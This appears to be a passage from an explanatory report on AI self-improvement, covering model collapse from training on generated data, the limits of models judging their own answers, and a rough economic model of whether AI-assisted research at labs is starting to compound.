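Chance alone can cause the loss of variety. Suppose a rare phrase appears in one sentence out of 1,000, and each new model is trained on 1,000 sentences generated by the previous model. The probability that none of those sentences contains the phrase is $0.999^{1000}$, about 37 per cent. If each model reproduces only phrases from its training sentences, the phrase can never return once it is missing from one model's training sentences.

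Errors can build up in the same way. On the toy problem, a program that fits only the coefficient $c$ in $y = cx^2$ to 100 real pairs has an expected error of about 0.001 above the noise floor. If each later version trains only on 100 new pairs generated from the previous version's fitted curve, with the usual noise, it inherits the previous version's errors and adds its own. After 50 generations, the expected error is about 0.05 above the floor.

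The outcome is very different if each version trains on all the pairs produced so far, including the original 100. New noise then makes up a smaller and smaller part of the data, and the expected error after many generations is

$$0.001 \times \left(1 + \tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{9} + \tfrac{1}{16} + \dots\right) \approx 0.0016$$

The losses follow the same series as the earlier gains, which never passes 1.65. So on this problem, collapse comes from throwing away the real data, not from adding generated data to it. Keeping the real data also keeps the rare phrase in the training set.

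Even so, 0.0016 is worse than the 0.001 the program started with. Keeping old data prevents most of the damage but produces no improvement. To improve, the loop needs a way to reject bad output, such as the interpreter in Absolute Zero or the proof checker in Schaul's example. Most self-training loops for language models filter their data, so these calculations describe the risk when the filter adds nothing and don't predict what a filtered loop will do.

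### Can a model judge better than it answers?

When no checker exists, the model often filters its own answers. This can work if judging an answer is easier than producing one, as it clearly is for some problems. For example, finding two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,051 takes a search, but one multiplication confirms that 83 and 97 are correct.

Suppose a model answers a share $p$ of questions correctly, then accepts correct answers with probability $a$ and wrong ones with probability $b$. The share of correct answers among those it accepts is

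$$\frac{pa}{pa + (1-p)b}$$

With $p = 0.6$, $a = 0.73$ and $b = 0.27$, filtering raises the share of correct answers from 60 to 80 per cent. If $a$ and $b$ are equal, the share stays at 60 per cent. A model that accepts everything it writes judges 60 per cent of these answers correctly but filters out none of the wrong ones. The gap between $a$ and $b$ therefore matters more than the model's overall accuracy as a judge, and it may be small when the same misunderstanding leads the model to write a wrong answer and then accept it.

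Most of the evidence suggests that models lack this advantage over their own answers. They often make their reasoning worse when they revise it without outside feedback. For this, Chen and colleagues cite an influential 2023 finding by Huang and others, which concerns much weaker models than today's. The finding also doesn't separate recognising a mistake from repairing it, and a model might do the first but fail at the second.

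Chen and colleagues describe a later study of which qualities improve when a model revises its work, covering literary translation by nine models in seven language pairs. Revision mainly improved fluency, style and terminology. It improved faithfulness to the original less, and less consistently. It also moved the text towards what the revising model would have written anyway. A loop that rewarded such revisions could produce steadily more fluent text without making it more accurate. Models do better when they revisit explicit requirements they can check one at a time, such as a word limit.

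Chen and colleagues rank evaluators from formal verifiers at the top to a model's unaided self-evaluation at the bottom, and observe that self-improvement has worked best with the highest-ranked evaluators. The results in this report fit that pattern, but the quality of the evaluator may not fully explain it, because formal verifiers exist mainly in mathematics and programming, where improvement may be easier for other reasons too.

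### A laboratory that improves its own models

At an AI company, people, models and computers work together to improve the next model. Sunehag's definition can cover such a company if human and machine work are counted separately. Suppose the company can supply 100 researcher hours and 200,000 machine hours a day. An improvement that requires 1,000 researcher hours and a million machine hours takes at least ten days, because the researchers need ten days and the machines five. If the next improvement requires 400 researcher hours and 1.6 million machine hours, the researchers need four days and the machines eight. The minimum time falls to eight days although the machine work has risen by 60 per cent, and computing has replaced people as the limit.

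Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published figures that suggest a shift of this kind. According to Chen and colleagues, the company reported that as of May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged, while people still chose which research problems to pursue. Cunningham and colleagues add that the amount of code merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. More code doesn't necessarily mean more progress, and staff estimated a smaller gain in their own productivity, about fourfold, in Anthropic's documentation for its Claude Mythos Preview model. In a survey of technical workers by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

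Results on tests of research skill are uneven as well. Models generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours for an optimisation problem, but they solve few complex debugging problems. Automation figures therefore can't show whether progress is compounding, since a company could automate four-fifths of its work and still have to wait for the remaining fifth.

Cunningham and colleagues model the whole loop. They write $A$ for algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when the computing needed to train a model of given ability halves. $C$ stands for the ability of the models, and $\dot A$ for the rate at which $A$ rises. Their condition uses elasticities. The elasticity of one quantity to another, written $\varepsilon$, is the percentage by which the first changes when the second rises by 1 per cent. With the number of researchers and chips held constant, progress accelerates by itself if

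$$\varepsilon_{\dot A, A} + \varepsilon_{\dot A, C}\;\varepsilon_{C, A} > 1$$

The first term measures how past discoveries affect the pace of new ones. The second represents the loop in which better algorithms produce better models, which then help find better algorithms. If the sum is exactly 1, growth is exponential, and if it is lower, growth slows. The three cases correspond to the three rows of the chip table.

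To compare the condition with data, the researchers rearrange it as a product of three numbers:

$$\frac{g_A}{g_R} \times \varepsilon_{R,C} \times \varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

Here $R$ is total research effort, and $g_A$ and $g_R$ are the growth rates of algorithmic efficiency and research effort. Efficiency and effort have both roughly tripled each year, so the first number is about 1. The third is about 6.5 when ability is measured with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The second number must therefore be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each extra point on the index has to make AI research at least about 15 per cent more productive. Cunningham and colleagues estimate from the gains engineers report that the actual figure has been around 9 per cent since coding agents appeared.

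With 9 per cent, the product is about 0.59, which has the same role as the ratio of successive gains. In this model, a single 1 per cent increase in research effort eventually raises algorithmic efficiency by 1 per cent. The resulting better models add another 0.59 per cent to research effort, then 0.34 per cent, and so on, for a total of about 2.4 per cent. The feedback more than doubles the effect of outside investment but is not strong enough to replace it.

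The researchers call this calculation very rough, and its answer depends on the inputs. If algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold, as in one estimate they list, the threshold falls to about 7 per cent and the estimated 9 per cent would be enough. Faster growth in research effort raises the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing spent on running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months, and the assumed threefold yearly growth in effort largely leaves this out. If total effort is really growing fivefold a year, the threshold is about 23 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that self-sustaining acceleration is probably not happening yet, but that the feedback has been getting stronger and could cross the threshold soon.

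Crossing the threshold where improvement starts to compound might speed up progress only temporarily. Suppose training has two stages that use equal amounts of computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that stage no longer needed any computing, the total would only halve, and further progress would depend on the stage that AI can't improve. A shortage of chips for experiments could have the same effect. Models might also get better rapidly at tuning algorithms, where results are easy to check, but much more slowly at other work.

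Money creates another feedback loop, because better models earn more income, which the company can spend on chips and data. This loop could keep progress accelerating even if the research loop alone is too weak, but it adds resources, so it isn't evidence that the improver has become more efficient. To separate the two effects, outsiders would need to know how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing inside the laboratories, how they divide their research spending between people and computing, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. Cunningham and colleagues list these as the biggest unknowns, and they found no public data on the laboratories' spending on running AI models for their own research.
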